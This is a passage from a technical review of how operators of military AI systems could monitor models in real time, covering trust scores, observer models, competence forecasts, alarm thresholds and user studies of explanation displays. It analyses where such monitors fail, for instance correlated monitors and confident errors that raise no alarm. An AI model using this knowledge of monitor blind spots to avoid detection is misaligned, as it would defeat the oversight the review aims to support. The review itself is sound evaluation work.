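Finally, it divides stability by uncertainty and treats the result as a t statistic, the quantity statisticians use to test whether an average differs from zero:

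$$t = \frac{z}{\sqrt{V/\nu}}, \qquad \text{trust} = 1 - 2\Pr(T_\nu > |t|)$$

$T_\nu$ is a random variable that has Student's t distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom. The software calculates $\nu$ from the same terms as $V$. If $\nu$ is large and the denominator is 0.5, a correlation of 0.9 gives $z = 1.47$, $t = 2.94$ and a trust score of 0.997, and a correlation of 0.3 gives a trust score of 0.46.

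### Flight paths and handwritten letters

To test the method, Baugh and colleagues collected 480 real airline flight paths between Atlanta and Orlando from a public tracking site. They added 481 abnormal paths, made by varying a set of hand-drawn ones, and trained a simple network to label a picture of each path as normal or abnormal. They left out the usual techniques for making a network more stable because these would have affected the stability they wanted to measure.

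The resulting map had two main regions of low trust. In one, flights veered west into Alabama and Mississippi, where the training data had few examples, and the score was low because uncertainty was high. In the other, normal and abnormal paths lay close together, and the explanations were unstable. Separating the two is useful because more training flights over those states might fix the first region, while the second needs a more stable network.

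Trust was also lower for flights far from the centre of their class on the plane. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method uses the same plane to choose each flight's neighbour. An outlier is likely to differ quite a lot from its nearest neighbour, so a low correlation between their maps is expected even if the classifier is working well.

As a second check, the researchers trained a network on handwritten digits and showed it handwritten letters. Trust scores clustered towards the high end of the scale for digits and the low end for letters, with little overlap. Some letters scored high, which the researchers attribute to their resemblance to digits, as with "B" and "8".

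The paper lacks the figures an operator would most need. It does not give the flight classifier's accuracy or the share of its errors that received low scores, and although the map marks misclassified flights in red, the text does not count them. It also does not mention keeping any flights out of training, so the scores may describe how the network handles examples it has already learned. For the letters, it gives no detection rate at any threshold and does not compare the scores with the network's ordinary confidence, which might have separated the letters just as well.

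### What the trust score measures

The most obvious of several problems with the derivation is that the trust formula ignores the sign of $t$, so correlations of 0.9 and −0.9 get the same score. But a correlation of −0.9 means the classifier relied on nearly opposite parts of two similar images, which is about as unstable as it could be. A one-tailed test would correct this by counting only positive correlations as evidence of stability.

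Baugh and colleagues also describe the p-value, which is one minus the trust score, as the probability of wrongly trusting the prediction. A p-value is actually the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real stability. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 outputs have no real stability, and that 120 of the other 200 score above 0.95. By chance, 5% of the 800, or 40, will also score above 0.95. So 40 of the 160 high-scoring outputs, or 25%, have no real stability, although Baugh and colleagues' description would suggest at most 5%. The label can also be wrong when the stability is real, since a classifier that labels every bus "tank", always because of the windows, would have very stable explanations.

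Baugh and colleagues also assume that $z$ has a variance of 1, reasoning that the correlation describes a whole population. But a correlation over a whole population is a fixed number with no sampling variance. If the pixels are a sample, the standard formula gives a variance of about $1/(n-3)$ for $n$ independent pairs, or a standard deviation of about 0.15 for a Grad-CAM map with 49 cells. A correlation of 0.5 would then be 3.7 standard deviations from zero, rather than the 0.55 their assumption implies. Neighbouring cells are not independent, so the true figure is probably between the two.

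A deeper problem is that the numerator of the ratio describes the explanations, while the denominator describes the output. In an ordinary t statistic, the denominator estimates the spread of the numerator. The estimate of $\sigma_k^2$ here also includes the gradient of the loss, the error measure that training reduces. Multiplying the loss function by two wouldn't change which weights are best, but it would double the denominator and halve $t$. In the example above, the score for a correlation of 0.9 would drop from 0.997 to 0.86, even though the classifier was the same.

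The loss gradient is also a problem because computing a loss normally requires the correct label, which nobody has during a mission. The paper does not explain what would replace it. It is also unclear which label the software used for the handwritten letters, since no digit is the correct label for a letter.

The paper offers a faster approximation, which sets $\sigma_k^2 = (L')^2/g_k^2$, where $L'$ is the loss gradient with respect to the output. For a network with a single output and $n$ weights that affect it, the gradients $g_k$ then cancel:

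$$V = \sum_k g_k^2\,\frac{(L')^2}{g_k^2} = n(L')^2, \qquad \nu = n, \qquad t = \frac{z}{|L'|}$$

If the software used the model's own answer as the label, $L'$ would depend only on the output. The "uncertainty" would then be the model's ordinary confidence in another form, with the same faults. The full version does not simplify this way, and the paper does not specify which version produced the flight map.

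A stability score could still be a useful warning even if it can't be read as a probability, just as a thermometer with an arbitrary scale can show that an engine is getting hotter. But its designers would have to set the alarm threshold from recorded errors, and the display should not show a score of 0.95 as "95% trustworthy".

### An observer that copies the model

A year earlier, Russell, Green and colleagues (2023) at the same company proposed a monitor that would work during the mission. In *Using AI to Increase Trust in AI*, they call the approach "Digital Neurology", by analogy with examining a patient. A doctor can watch the patient's behaviour, record electrical signals or scan the working brain. The AI counterparts are to observe the model's behaviour, record its outputs for many inputs and look for parts of the network with particular functions.

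The central idea is to build a second model, the observer, that copies a model whose internals the user cannot inspect. The observer would accompany an autonomous aircraft, as an instructor accompanies a student pilot, and detect signs of abnormal processing or unexpected situations. Analysts could inspect the observer's internals, so they could study it in place of the original.

In the planned experiment, the black box would be PilotNet, an NVIDIA network that turns camera images into steering angles. The driving simulator CARLA would generate the footage, including rare events such as accidents and blinding sun. The observer would learn to reproduce PilotNet's steering from the footage, together with measures of what influenced each decision, such as Shapley values. PilotNet can display the parts of the image it relies on, so the researchers could check whether, when both models turn the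 wheel by, say, ten degrees, they do so for the same reason.

The paper proposes this experiment but does not run it. In earlier work, the company showed that an observer could learn to predict another model's behaviour, given enough examples to cover the problem. But Russell and colleagues acknowledge that a copy can make the same decisions for different reasons. Their plan also ends with a person writing an explanation report by hand, so even a successful experiment would not test live monitoring.

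The copy learns how the original behaves only in the situations in the footage, so it would be least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where an operator needs it most. A growing gap between the two models' steering angles might serve as a warning, like disagreement among the switchable models in *War Elephants*, but it wouldn't reveal errors that both models made.

### Systems that forecast their own competence

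Other researchers try to predict how well a system will perform in the current conditions. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded this work through its Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme. *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) describes a version from the arms company BAE Systems for a network that estimates the distance to obstacles ahead of a simulated car.

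They generated 80,000 images in rain, snow, dusk, darkness and other conditions. Their software learned which conditions affected the network's performance. It also grouped similar patterns of activations into "strategies" and learned which strategy normally went with which conditions. If the network uses a strategy in the dark that it has previously used only in sunshine, it is probably handling the image wrongly. Feldman and colleagues want something close to this from a display of activations, but here the software checks for the mismatch, so the operator does not have to interpret a picture.

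Planer and Sierchio report that the system identified more than 95% of the conditions that mattered and predicted the network's strategy correctly 90% of the time. Its performance forecasts scored 80% with a few broad conditions and 99% with all the detail it had learned. These are the best figures for any competence monitor discussed here, but they come from a single simulator. The short paper reports no tests in types of weather missing from the training images.

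A forecast can also go out of date during a mission. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, also with DARPA funding, therefore had a simulated delivery robot check when to make a new one. Before setting out, the robot simulates the trip many times, estimates its chance of success and stores what it expects to observe at each step. On the way, it computes a surprise index for each observation $e$, which is the total probability of everything less likely than $e$:

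$$SI(e) = \sum_{p(E)<p(e)} p(E)$$

Suppose the robot predicts a 70% chance of seeing no craters, 20% of one, 7% of two and 3% of three. If it sees one crater, the index is 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.10. If it sees two, the index is 0.03, which is below the threshold of 0.05, so the robot runs the simulation again from its current position and reports a new estimate.

In 100 attempts per method, the researchers moved the obstacles after ten steps without updating the robot's map. Robots that revised their forecasts made significantly more deliveries than those that relied on the initial forecast or picked a destination at random. When the obstacles stayed put, revising made no difference. The forecasts also rose and fell with the difficulty of the task. However, the robot's simulator used exactly the same rules of motion as the world it moved in, and a drone's simulator would be less accurate. The robot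 also counted craters correctly, but if a drone's vision model mistakes a bus for an expected tank, the error will not register as a surprise.

Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, place such forecasts in a wider framework with five factors: the expected outcome, the quality of the planning method, the validity of the system's model of the world, its alignment with the user's intent, and its past experience. They give working calculations for the first two and discuss the other three as open problems. An operator checking whether a system is behaving as intended would care most about its alignment with the user's intent and the validity of its world model. Conlon and colleagues partly address the validity of the world model, because a surprising observation suggests that the model is wrong.

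### Live scores and fixed scorecards

All these scores change with the input or the situation, whereas a scorecard records what people have established about a system before they use it. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) presents a scorecard from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. An expert rates the system for a specific task on five dimensions, each from level 1 (not addressed) to level 4 (comprehensive). The system gets the highest level at which it meets every requirement.

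Steinmetz and colleagues rated ChatGPT, running GPT-4, for answering nuclear science questions, and PhaseNet, a network that picks out earthquake waves, for analysing Italian records:

| | ChatGPT | PhaseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Performance characterization | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | 2 | 1 |
| Usability | 3 | 1 |

The levels describe how much is known about a system, not how good it is. PhaseNet got a 3 for performance because its developers had measured, on data from the task itself, that it finds about 80% of waves, give or take five points. A system that found only 30% could get the same rating if its developers had measured that equally well.

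European defence planners have similar tools. The TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) describes the safeAI-kit, software from the German consultancy IABG that tests a model's data, performance, robustness, explainability and uncertainty. The customer receives the results as a report.

Neither kind of rating can replace the other. PhaseNet's levels would stay the same if a sensor failed tomorrow, whereas a live score might drop within seconds. But a live score does not show whether anyone has tested it. Developers could therefore apply the scorecard to the live score and record how often it catches errors and raises false alarms, and in which conditions they measured this. Baugh and colleagues' paper would supply none of these figures, so an operator who saw a trust score of 0.95 would have no measured error rate for it.

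## Turning the signals into a display that can be read in time

An operator could have dozens of readings for each model, including activation factors, saliency maps, probe outputs, complexity scores and trust scores. Nobody could follow them all during a mission. A designer has to decide what the operator needs to know, how to display it and when to interrupt the operator.

### What the agent is doing, why, and what it expects

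Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory addressed what a display should show with their situation-awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, in which an agent is a robot or piece of software that acts with some independence. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) describes the SAT model as one of two main approaches. The other, by Lyons, separates facts about the robot from what the robot has registered about the people around it.

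The SAT model adapts Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person notices what is happening, understands what it means and predicts what will happen next. *Army scientists improve human-agent teaming by making AI agents more transparent* (2018) sets out three matching levels of information. Level 1 is the agent's current state, goals and plans. Level 2 is its reasoning and the constraints it considers. Level 3 is what the agent expects to happen, with the likelihood of success and the uncertainty of the forecast. In later experiments the laboratory treated uncertainty as a separate layer.

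A submarine scenario shows what each level adds to an alert. It comes from Anneken, Burkart and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance*, a white paper by the German sensor maker Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB. An AI system scans the view from the submarine's mast and finds three vessels. It labels two as civilian but cannot settle on a label for the third. Anneken and colleagues did not design their alert around the SAT model, but its contents fit the levels well:

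| Level | Question | Contents of the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the system doing? | Tracking a third vessel, unclassified, close and heading for the submarine |
| 2 | Why? | The rigging suggests a training ship (28% confidence), and an object at the bow suggests a patrol boat (20%) |
| 3 | What does it expect? | A possible collision if the vessel is civilian, an attack if it is military |
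| Uncertainty | How firm is this? | Confidence is too low to choose a label, so an officer must decide |

With level 1 alone, the officer knows which vessel to check. Level 2 shows where to look. In the scenario, the officer zooms in on the bow, recognizes a whaling harpoon and concludes that the vessel is a fishing boat. Level 3 shows what depends on the vessel's identity, and the officer orders the submarine to dive to avoid a collision.

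The screens are mock-ups, but Anneken and colleagues produced the explanations by running existing methods on a photograph of a whaling ship. They chose the photograph for this purpose, and the network's confidence happened to be low. If its confidence in "patrol boat" had been as high as the toy classifier's when it labeled a crane as a tank, no warning would have appeared and level 3 would have predicted an attack. The SAT model shows an agent's view of the situation, so when that view is wrong, every level can be wrong even if the display is clear.

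The model also assumes that the agent has a plan, reasons for it and a forecast. Planning software has all three, and a designer can display them directly. An image classifier has no list of reasons, so the designer has to fill level 2 with saliency maps or probe readings, which are only estimates.

### Drawing the information

*Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019), a review for the Army laboratory, covers ways of displaying this information. It recommends thirteen general principles from a textbook by Wickens and colleagues, several of which apply directly to an AI operator's screen. Readings that the operator must combine should sit close together, share a colour or form a pattern. Colours should change in distinct steps, because people judge gradual shades poorly, and red should mean the same thing on every panel. The screen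 should show information that the operator would otherwise have to remember. Where possible, it should also show predictions, because acting before a problem occurs is usually better than reacting to it.

A display for drone swarms, which the review takes from Fuchs and colleagues, uses each drone's battery level to predict what ground it can still cover. The software shows this on a map, so the user doesn't have to work out what a 30% charge means for the mission. Dark shading marks ground already covered, light shading marks ground still to be covered, and areas beyond the battery's range stay unshaded. A yellow line means a drone can reach its next waypoint but not get home, and a red line means it can't reach the waypoint.

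A designer could show a model's competence in the same way, by shading the parts of the route where the terrain and weather resemble the model's training data. The operator would then see the risk before the drone arrived, instead of watching a familiarity score fall afterwards. This would only cover risks that someone can map in advance, so it would miss a new kind of decoy.

Uncertainty is harder to display. Cha and colleagues point out that people misread probabilities near the ends of the scale. A rise from 0.50 to 0.55 changes the odds from 1:1 to about 1.2:1. A rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks even smaller, but it changes the odds from 19:1 to 99:1. On a trust display, 0.95 would mean one error in 20 and 0.99 would mean one in 100, so "1 in 20" may be a better label than "0.95".

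The review favours graphics over bare numbers, partly because people seem to sort uncertainty into a few categories anyway. In one design, a skull and crossbones stands for a hostile object and a dove for a friendly one, and the picture degrades as the identification becomes less certain. The review also found it useful to state the reason for the uncertainty, such as not knowing the condition of a road. For an AI operator, a note such as "no night images in training" would be more useful than a score of 0.62.

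Fading uncertain icons makes them less noticeable, which suits a commander who wants to concentrate on firm information. But an AI operator is looking for doubtful outputs, so uncertain items should probably stand out most on the operator's screen.

### A planner's screen and a squad's screen

Cha and colleagues describe two very different displays that the laboratory built from the same SAT model. The first was for IMPACT, a project in which one person manages air, ground and sea vehicles defending a base. The agent recommends plan A and offers plan B as an alternative. An early version showed the factors behind each plan in a divided circle. The circles were stacked, so users had to compare the plans feature by feature. They also made little use of the map, which took up much of the screen.

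The redesign puts both plans on the same four scales, for time, coverage, fuel and general capability. Each plan has a circle on every scale, and a higher circle means the plan does better. The scales run from most important on the left to least important on the right and get narrower, which shows the agent's priorities without a separate chart. A hollow circle means the agent is uncertain, and yellow text at the same height gives the reason.

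The second display was for the Autonomous Squad Member, a small robot that accompanies infantry. Soldiers who might come under fire have time only for a glance, so the designers used a short row of icons for the robot's current goal, its main reason and the resources it was expected to use. One solid square beside the battery icon means the robot will certainly use one unit of energy, and a see-through square next to it means the robot may use a second.

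Because the display is so brief, the squad can see the robot's main reason but not how the robot weighed it against others. The review suggests making this available on request. Cha and colleagues also concluded that information about uncertainty was not particularly useful to the squad, because the squad made decisions so quickly. That conclusion may not apply to an AI operator, who must decide whether to keep using the model at all.

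The Army Research Laboratory's Transparent Multi-Modal Crew Interface project applied similar ideas to robotic tanks. The laboratory's *Researchers improve human-AI interaction for combat vehicles* (2020) describes several software additions to the screen soldiers use to control the Next Generation Combat Vehicle. Active-duty soldiers tested them in a laboratory, and the researchers passed the more mature ones to an engineering programme for installation in a demonstration vehicle. The team also developed sound and touch cues about the robotic vehicle's state, which a soldier can notice while looking elsewhere.

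One problem, according to Brandon Perelman, a researcher on the project, is that a user may not know whether an AI has frozen or is still working. Perelman told C4ISRNET, a defence news outlet, that in laboratory tests the designs improved soldiers' ability to predict the AI's movements by 60% and let them choose between courses of action 40% faster. Neither account gives the number of soldiers tested or their baseline performance. Predicting a vehicle's movements also differs from judging them, since a soldier could correctly predict a robotic tank's route without knowing whether it is a good one.

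### Understanding now and understanding later

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a study of military AI, distinguishes two kinds of transparency. Display transparency gives users a real-time understanding of what the system is doing. Explainability gives them the logic or factors behind an action or recommendation after the fact. The study's committee thought that people in fast military operations would base their decisions mainly on display transparency. Explanations would mostly help with later decisions, by improving users' mental model of how the system works. They can also help with the current decision when users have time to study them.

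By this division, much of what *War Elephants* would put on the live screen is explanation. A saliency map shows what influenced an output the model has already produced, and activation factors need interpretation. An AI operator could learn a great deal from either during training or after a mission. During an engagement, a simpler reading derived from them would probably be more useful, such as a warning that the model is relying on the background rather than the vehicle.

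Experts disagree about how much to show live. The committee describes one view that real-time displays will matter more as AI systems learn and change, because users' mental models will go out of date. The opposing view is that people in combat will be too busy to evaluate an AI system, so they must learn about it in briefings beforehand and reviews afterwards. This is a serious objection to displays for warfighters. It is a weaker objection to displays for a separate AI operator, who has no other task but would still have to decide quickly.

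The National Academies cite studies in which explanations increased trust even though they contained no meaningful new information. Adding a heatmap to every output may therefore make users more trusting without making them better at spotting mistakes.

ARCADE, a debriefing tool, is an example of explanation after the event. MIT Lincoln Laboratory is developing it for the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly with crewed fighters. Fighter pilots normally meet after a flight to work out why it went as it did, but an uncrewed aircraft has no pilot to question. Pilots can instead ask ARCADE what the aircraft did, and it answers using the mission plan and flight data. The Air Force's experimental unit for these aircraft has received a prototype for testing.

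ARCADE's main benefit is speed, since a debriefing can raise dozens of questions that pilots would otherwise have to answer from the raw data. MIT Lincoln Laboratory acknowledges that ARCADE shares the problems of public language models, including invented answers, and that commercial models don't use pilots' vocabulary. ARCADE's answers are a second system's reconstruction of events. On the ground, a pilot who doubts an answer can check the raw data, but there would rarely be time for that in the air.

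Debriefings could also improve the live display, because each confirmed mistake gives engineers another labelled failure for training probes and setting alarm thresholds, and such examples are scarce.

### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor usually produces a score, and the software raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Suppose 10 of a model's 1,000 decisions are faulty, and the monitor catches 95% of the faulty decisions and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. On average, it flags 9.5 faulty decisions and 49.5 of the 990 sound ones, so only about 16% of its 59 alarms are real.

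In general, if $p$ is the share of decisions that are faulty, $s$ the share of faults the monitor catches and $f$ the share of sound decisions it wrongly flags, then

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

Cha and colleagues describe the same mistake in medicine, where people misinterpret a positive test because they overlook how rare the disease is. A label such as "95% accurate" on an AI operator's screen would encourage this mistake.

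How likely an alarm is to be real also depends on the conditions. If bad weather raises the share of faulty decisions to 30% and the monitor works as well as before, 89% of its alarms are real, compared with 2% when only one decision in 1,000 is faulty. A display could adjust for this by estimating the current fault rate from the weather and terrain, but the monitor's accuracy may change with the weather too.

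An alarm that is usually false can still be worth acting on. In the original example, there are about five false alarms for each real one, so interrupting at every alarm does less harm overall than ignoring the alarms if missing a fault is more than about five times as harmful as interrupting a sound decision. Missing a fault might be that much worse when an interruption only delays a shot by a few seconds, but this is much less likely if each interruption leaves a ship undefended.

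The calculation assumes the operator keeps responding. If the model makes one decision a second, 59 alarms in 1,000 decisions is about one every 17 seconds.

### Graded alarms and a second signal

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more faults. Suppose the scores of sound and faulty decisions follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give the 95% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate above. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of sound decisions would catch 83% of faults, and 46% of its alarms would be real. A threshold that wrongly flags 0.1% would catch only 58% of faults, but 85% of its alarms would be real.

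A graded display can use two thresholds at once. It shows amber when the score passes the original threshold and red when it passes the strictest one. For 1,000 decisions, the average result is:

| | Faulty decisions | Sound decisions | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 5.8 | 1.0 | 85% |
| Amber | 3.7 | 48.5 | 7% |
| No alarm | 0.5 | 940.5 | 0.05% |

The operator now has about seven red alarms, most of them real, and can treat amber as a reason to look more closely when there is time. Grading keeps information that would be lost with a single alarm, but it does not make the monitor better at telling sound decisions from faulty ones. More than a third of the faults appear only in amber, so an operator who learned to ignore amber would miss them.

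A second signal adds information. Suppose a second monitor has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently. If the software raises an alarm only when both monitors flag a decision, it catches 9.0 of the 10 faults and wrongly flags 2.5 of the 990 sound decisions. The share of alarms that are real rises from 16% to 78%. If either monitor can raise the alarm, the software catches nearly every fault, but only 9% of the alarms are real.

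The gain depends heavily on the two monitors making errors independently. Suppose the second monitor also flags half of the sound decisions that the first one flags, perhaps because an odd shadow triggers both. The software then flags about 25 sound decisions, and only 27% of its alarms are real. Two scores computed from the same network's activations could easily overlap this much. A second monitor that uses a different sensor, or a model trained on different data, should work better. Waiting for three flagged video frames in a row helps less than it seems, because consecutive frames are so alike.

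Engineers would therefore have to test the two monitors together, as well as separately, to find out how often they fail at the same time.

### One figure or several

A single trust score is quick to read, but it can hide a low score on one measure. Suppose software scores a model from 0 to 1 on confidence, familiarity of the input, stability and agreement with a second model. If one model scores 0.75 on all four measures and another scores 0.95 on three but 0.15 on familiarity, both average 0.75, even though the second model's input may be unlike its training data.

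Showing the lowest score instead of the average would reveal the second model's low score. But a low score from any one monitor would then act as an alarm, so false alarms would be common. The lowest score also doesn't show what to do. An unfamiliar scene might call for a different model, while a blank camera would disable every model that relies on it.

A reasonable compromise is to show one overall state with its main cause beside it, such as "Amber: unfamiliar scene", and the separate scores close by. To apply the principle that related readings should form a pattern, a designer could scale the scores so that healthy ones appear as bars of equal height. An operator could then easily spot one short bar without reading numbers.

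A display can leave out detail until someone asks for it. In Anneken and colleagues' design, a warning appears first, and the heatmaps open when the officer clicks a button. The software logs the click, so investigators can later show that the officer saw the warning. They could not tell from the click whether the officer understood it, and a busy person may click just to clear the screen.

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) makes a similar division for civilian controllers. In live use, controllers would see the planned flight paths, the instructions ready to send and any conflicts between aircraft. A separate view shows the agent's reasoning for checking its competence, though controllers could also open it to query a decision. The researchers have built prototypes of both views but have not yet tested them with controllers.

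Hiding the reasoning by default works when a controller can judge the plan directly, for instance by checking that two flight paths stay apart. A person operating a military AI system often can't check a label like "tank" directly, so the default screen would need at least one indicator of whether the model is working as intended.

### Many vehicles on one screen

For a group of vehicles, the designer also has to decide what to combine. According to *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), *Drone Response*, a system for managing several drones, merges the task steps of all active drones into one diagram and marks each drone's current step, so a user can follow the whole group without opening a panel for each drone. *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2021) presents an interface that can overlay each robot with its direction and current task, or move robots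 and objects into panels at the edges of the screen, where a blinking red exclamation mark signals an error.

Averages are especially risky for large groups. If 49 drones have a trust score of 0.95 and the fiftieth drops to 0.10, the group's average falls only to 0.93. A display that shows the worst drone's score would reveal the failure, but larger groups also produce more false alarms. If each of the 50 drones makes one decision a second and each monitor wrongly flags 5% of sound decisions, the chance of at least one false alarm in any second is 92%. Reducing that chance to 5% would mean cutting each monitor's false-alarm rate to about 0.1%. At that rate, the monitor in the earlier example catches only 58% of faults.

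An AI operator might do better with a display that groups drones by the model they run. Ten alarms scattered on a map look like ten separate problems. If all ten come from drones running the same model, the model is the likely cause, and replacing it could fix them all. Grouping would also show the shared anomalies that Feldman and colleagues want to use as a trigger for disengagement. It would not reveal a mistake that every copy of the model makes with high confidence, because no drone would raise an alarm.

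### The warfighter's screen and the AI operator's

Warfighters need to know whether they can rely on the model's output, while AI operators need to know whether the model is the problem and whether another would do better. For the whaling boat, the submarine officer's alert might contain only a prompt to identify the third vessel by eye. The AI operator's alert might show that the vessel is unlike the training examples, that the model is likely to misjudge other whalers in the same waters, and that a second model has been tested on fishing fleets.

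The two screens have to agree where they overlap. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), writing for the Army Research Laboratory, recommend that interfaces clearly show changes in an AI system's capabilities, behaviour or potential biases. This matters a great deal if AI operators swap models in battle, because a warfighter who is used to how one model behaves could misjudge its replacement. The warfighter's screen should therefore show every swap and any task the new model does worse.

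Madison and colleagues also present OpsVision, a concept for commanders and their staff that places information in a mixed physical and virtual space. It has one mode for each person's own duties and another for joint work. The commander, a third user, would probably need to know less about each model than the AI operator and more about how a model's failure would affect the plan.

Cockpit displays for uncrewed aircraft are further along and are mainly for giving orders. GA-ASI (2026), the drone-making arm of the US company General Atomics, described a test at Edwards Air Force Base in which an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 drone through an interface called Bashi. The pilot could order manoeuvres, change waypoints, and assign patrols and engagements with airborne threats. In another demonstration, over the Nevada Test and Training Range, GA-ASI and its partners used a tablet in an F-22 to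 command an MQ-20 in flight. GA-ASI has also run a demonstration in which an F-35 pilot on the ground used a cockpit tablet to send commands by satellite to an airborne MQ-20.

The Air Force has since done this with one of the aircraft it is buying. The first such test, with Anduril's YFQ-44A, took place in early October 2026, according to *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026). *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) describes the pilot as giving the drone high-level directives. These are test displays, since the Air Force doesn't expect the aircraft to enter service until around the end of the decade.

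GA-ASI's account of the Edwards test lists the pilot's commands and mentions messages from the drone, but it doesn't describe any indicator of whether the drone's autonomy software was working as intended. Unpublished displays may include one. The publicly documented tool for understanding how these aircraft behave is ARCADE, which pilots use after landing.

Pilots may be unable to take in much more information. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, warned that connecting all the data could overwhelm the people who have to use it. Proposals have ranged from three to eight drones for each crewed fighter. Cropsey wants the pilot's decisions to be largely intuitive, and compared the ideal interface to a phone, which is complex inside but simple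 to use.

This supports giving the model's detailed readings to someone outside the cockpit and sending the pilot only a short status. But a phone's simplicity depends on it working reliably, and when it fails, its owner usually has time to find out why. A pilot with several armed drones would need the short status to come from a monitor with known error rates, or from an AI operator with a working radio link.

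## What experiments with users of such displays have found

Researchers have tested several displays of this kind by counting the mistakes people make when using them. In most experiments, the participant plays the warfighter and an AI system gives advice on a mission. The task in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) was closer to the AI operator's job, because participants had to judge whether the AI was right.

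The AI in the experiment detects cyberattacks on drones from network traffic and flight data, and it was correct about 81% of the time in testing. The 57 participants all had some experience with AI. Each checked the same 20 alerts after the event, which the researchers had chosen so that the AI was right on 14 and wrong on six. Some of the wrong verdicts had high confidence and some of the right ones had low confidence, so the confidence figure was not a reliable way to tell which verdicts were right.

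A third of the participants saw only the AI's verdict. Another third had a dashboard with Shapley values for each verdict, graphs of how each feature usually affects the result, the smallest change that would have led to a different verdict, and a tool for trying out other changes. The rest asked questions of a chatbot that drew on the same information. The software logged each participant's judgement before and after they used the interface.

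From these two judgements, Nguyen and colleagues calculated appropriate self-reliance:

$$\text{self-reliance} = \frac{\text{correct first judgements that the participant kept}}{\text{all correct first judgements on alerts the AI got wrong}}$$

Its counterpart, appropriate reliance on the AI, is the share of wrong first judgements that participants corrected when the AI was right. The averages were:

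| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Agreement with the AI | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Appropriate reliance on the AI | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Appropriate self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

Both interfaces made people more accurate, but also much more likely to abandon a correct judgement when the AI disagreed with it.

The gain in accuracy is smaller than it looks. Someone who accepted every verdict would have been right 70% of the time. The dashboard group beat that by four percentage points and the chat group by one.

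If each decision was simply to accept or reject the verdict, the averages also show that the gain came from accepting more correct verdicts. In that case, people who saw only the verdict accepted about 10.6 of the 14 correct verdicts and 4.2 of the six wrong ones, compared with 13.0 and 4.2 for people with the dashboard and 13.0 and 4.8 for people with the chatbot. Neither interface helped people catch more of the wrong verdicts, which is the AI operator's main task.

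By this count, the dashboard did less harm than the halved self-reliance score suggests. That score is noisy because it depends on at most six alerts per person. The published test statistic for the drop is also about four times what one would expect from 57 people whose scores varied so widely, so the drop may be less certain than the reported p < 0.001 implies.

It is still worrying that people rated the chatbot slightly more useful than the dashboard (4.10 against 3.90), even though they were slightly less accurate when using it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers make advice easier to accept, whereas a dashboard's raw readings encourage people to inspect the evidence.

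### Automation bias

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) defines automation bias as trusting a system completely without checking its results. This bias can lead people to accept a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. A person operating an AI system risks missing a problem this way whenever the display looks normal.

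A display can increase automation bias and improve accuracy at the same time. Suppose the AI's advice is right a fraction $r$ of the time, and the user accepts a fraction $a$ of the right advice and a fraction $b$ of the wrong advice. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = r\,a + (1-r)(1-b)$$

For example, suppose an AI is right in 950 of 1,000 decisions. Without a display, the user accepts 90% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice. With a display, the user accepts 96% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice. The user then makes 922 correct decisions instead of 885, but accepts wrong advice 40 times instead of 20.

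A display that leads users to accept more of an AI's advice, both good and bad, can make things worse if rejecting good advice only means taking a second look but accepting bad advice means firing at a bus. A study that reports only accuracy could easily miss this, because the more reliable the AI is, the less its errors affect the average.

Explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong advice because the software produces them for wrong answers as readily as for right ones. People may also be more receptive to explanations that support what they already think. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, tested this with 263 civilians without medical training. Participants decided how to prioritize casualties in simulated emergencies and then rated an AI's decisions. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times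 as great when the AI had made the same choice as the participant. Explanations had the most effect in those cases, which suggests that they reinforced trust rather than creating it.

That experiment, which DARPA funded, measured trust rather than whether decisions were correct. But if explanations mostly strengthen existing agreement, they will help little when the user and the AI make the same mistake.

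### Reasons that users can check

An explanation is more likely to expose a mistake when the user can compare it with another source of information. *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which an agent recommended a plan for a group of uncrewed vehicles and offered one alternative. Its recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. The more the agent's display revealed about its plans, the better participants performed and the more they trusted the agent, without taking longer or having a heavier workload.

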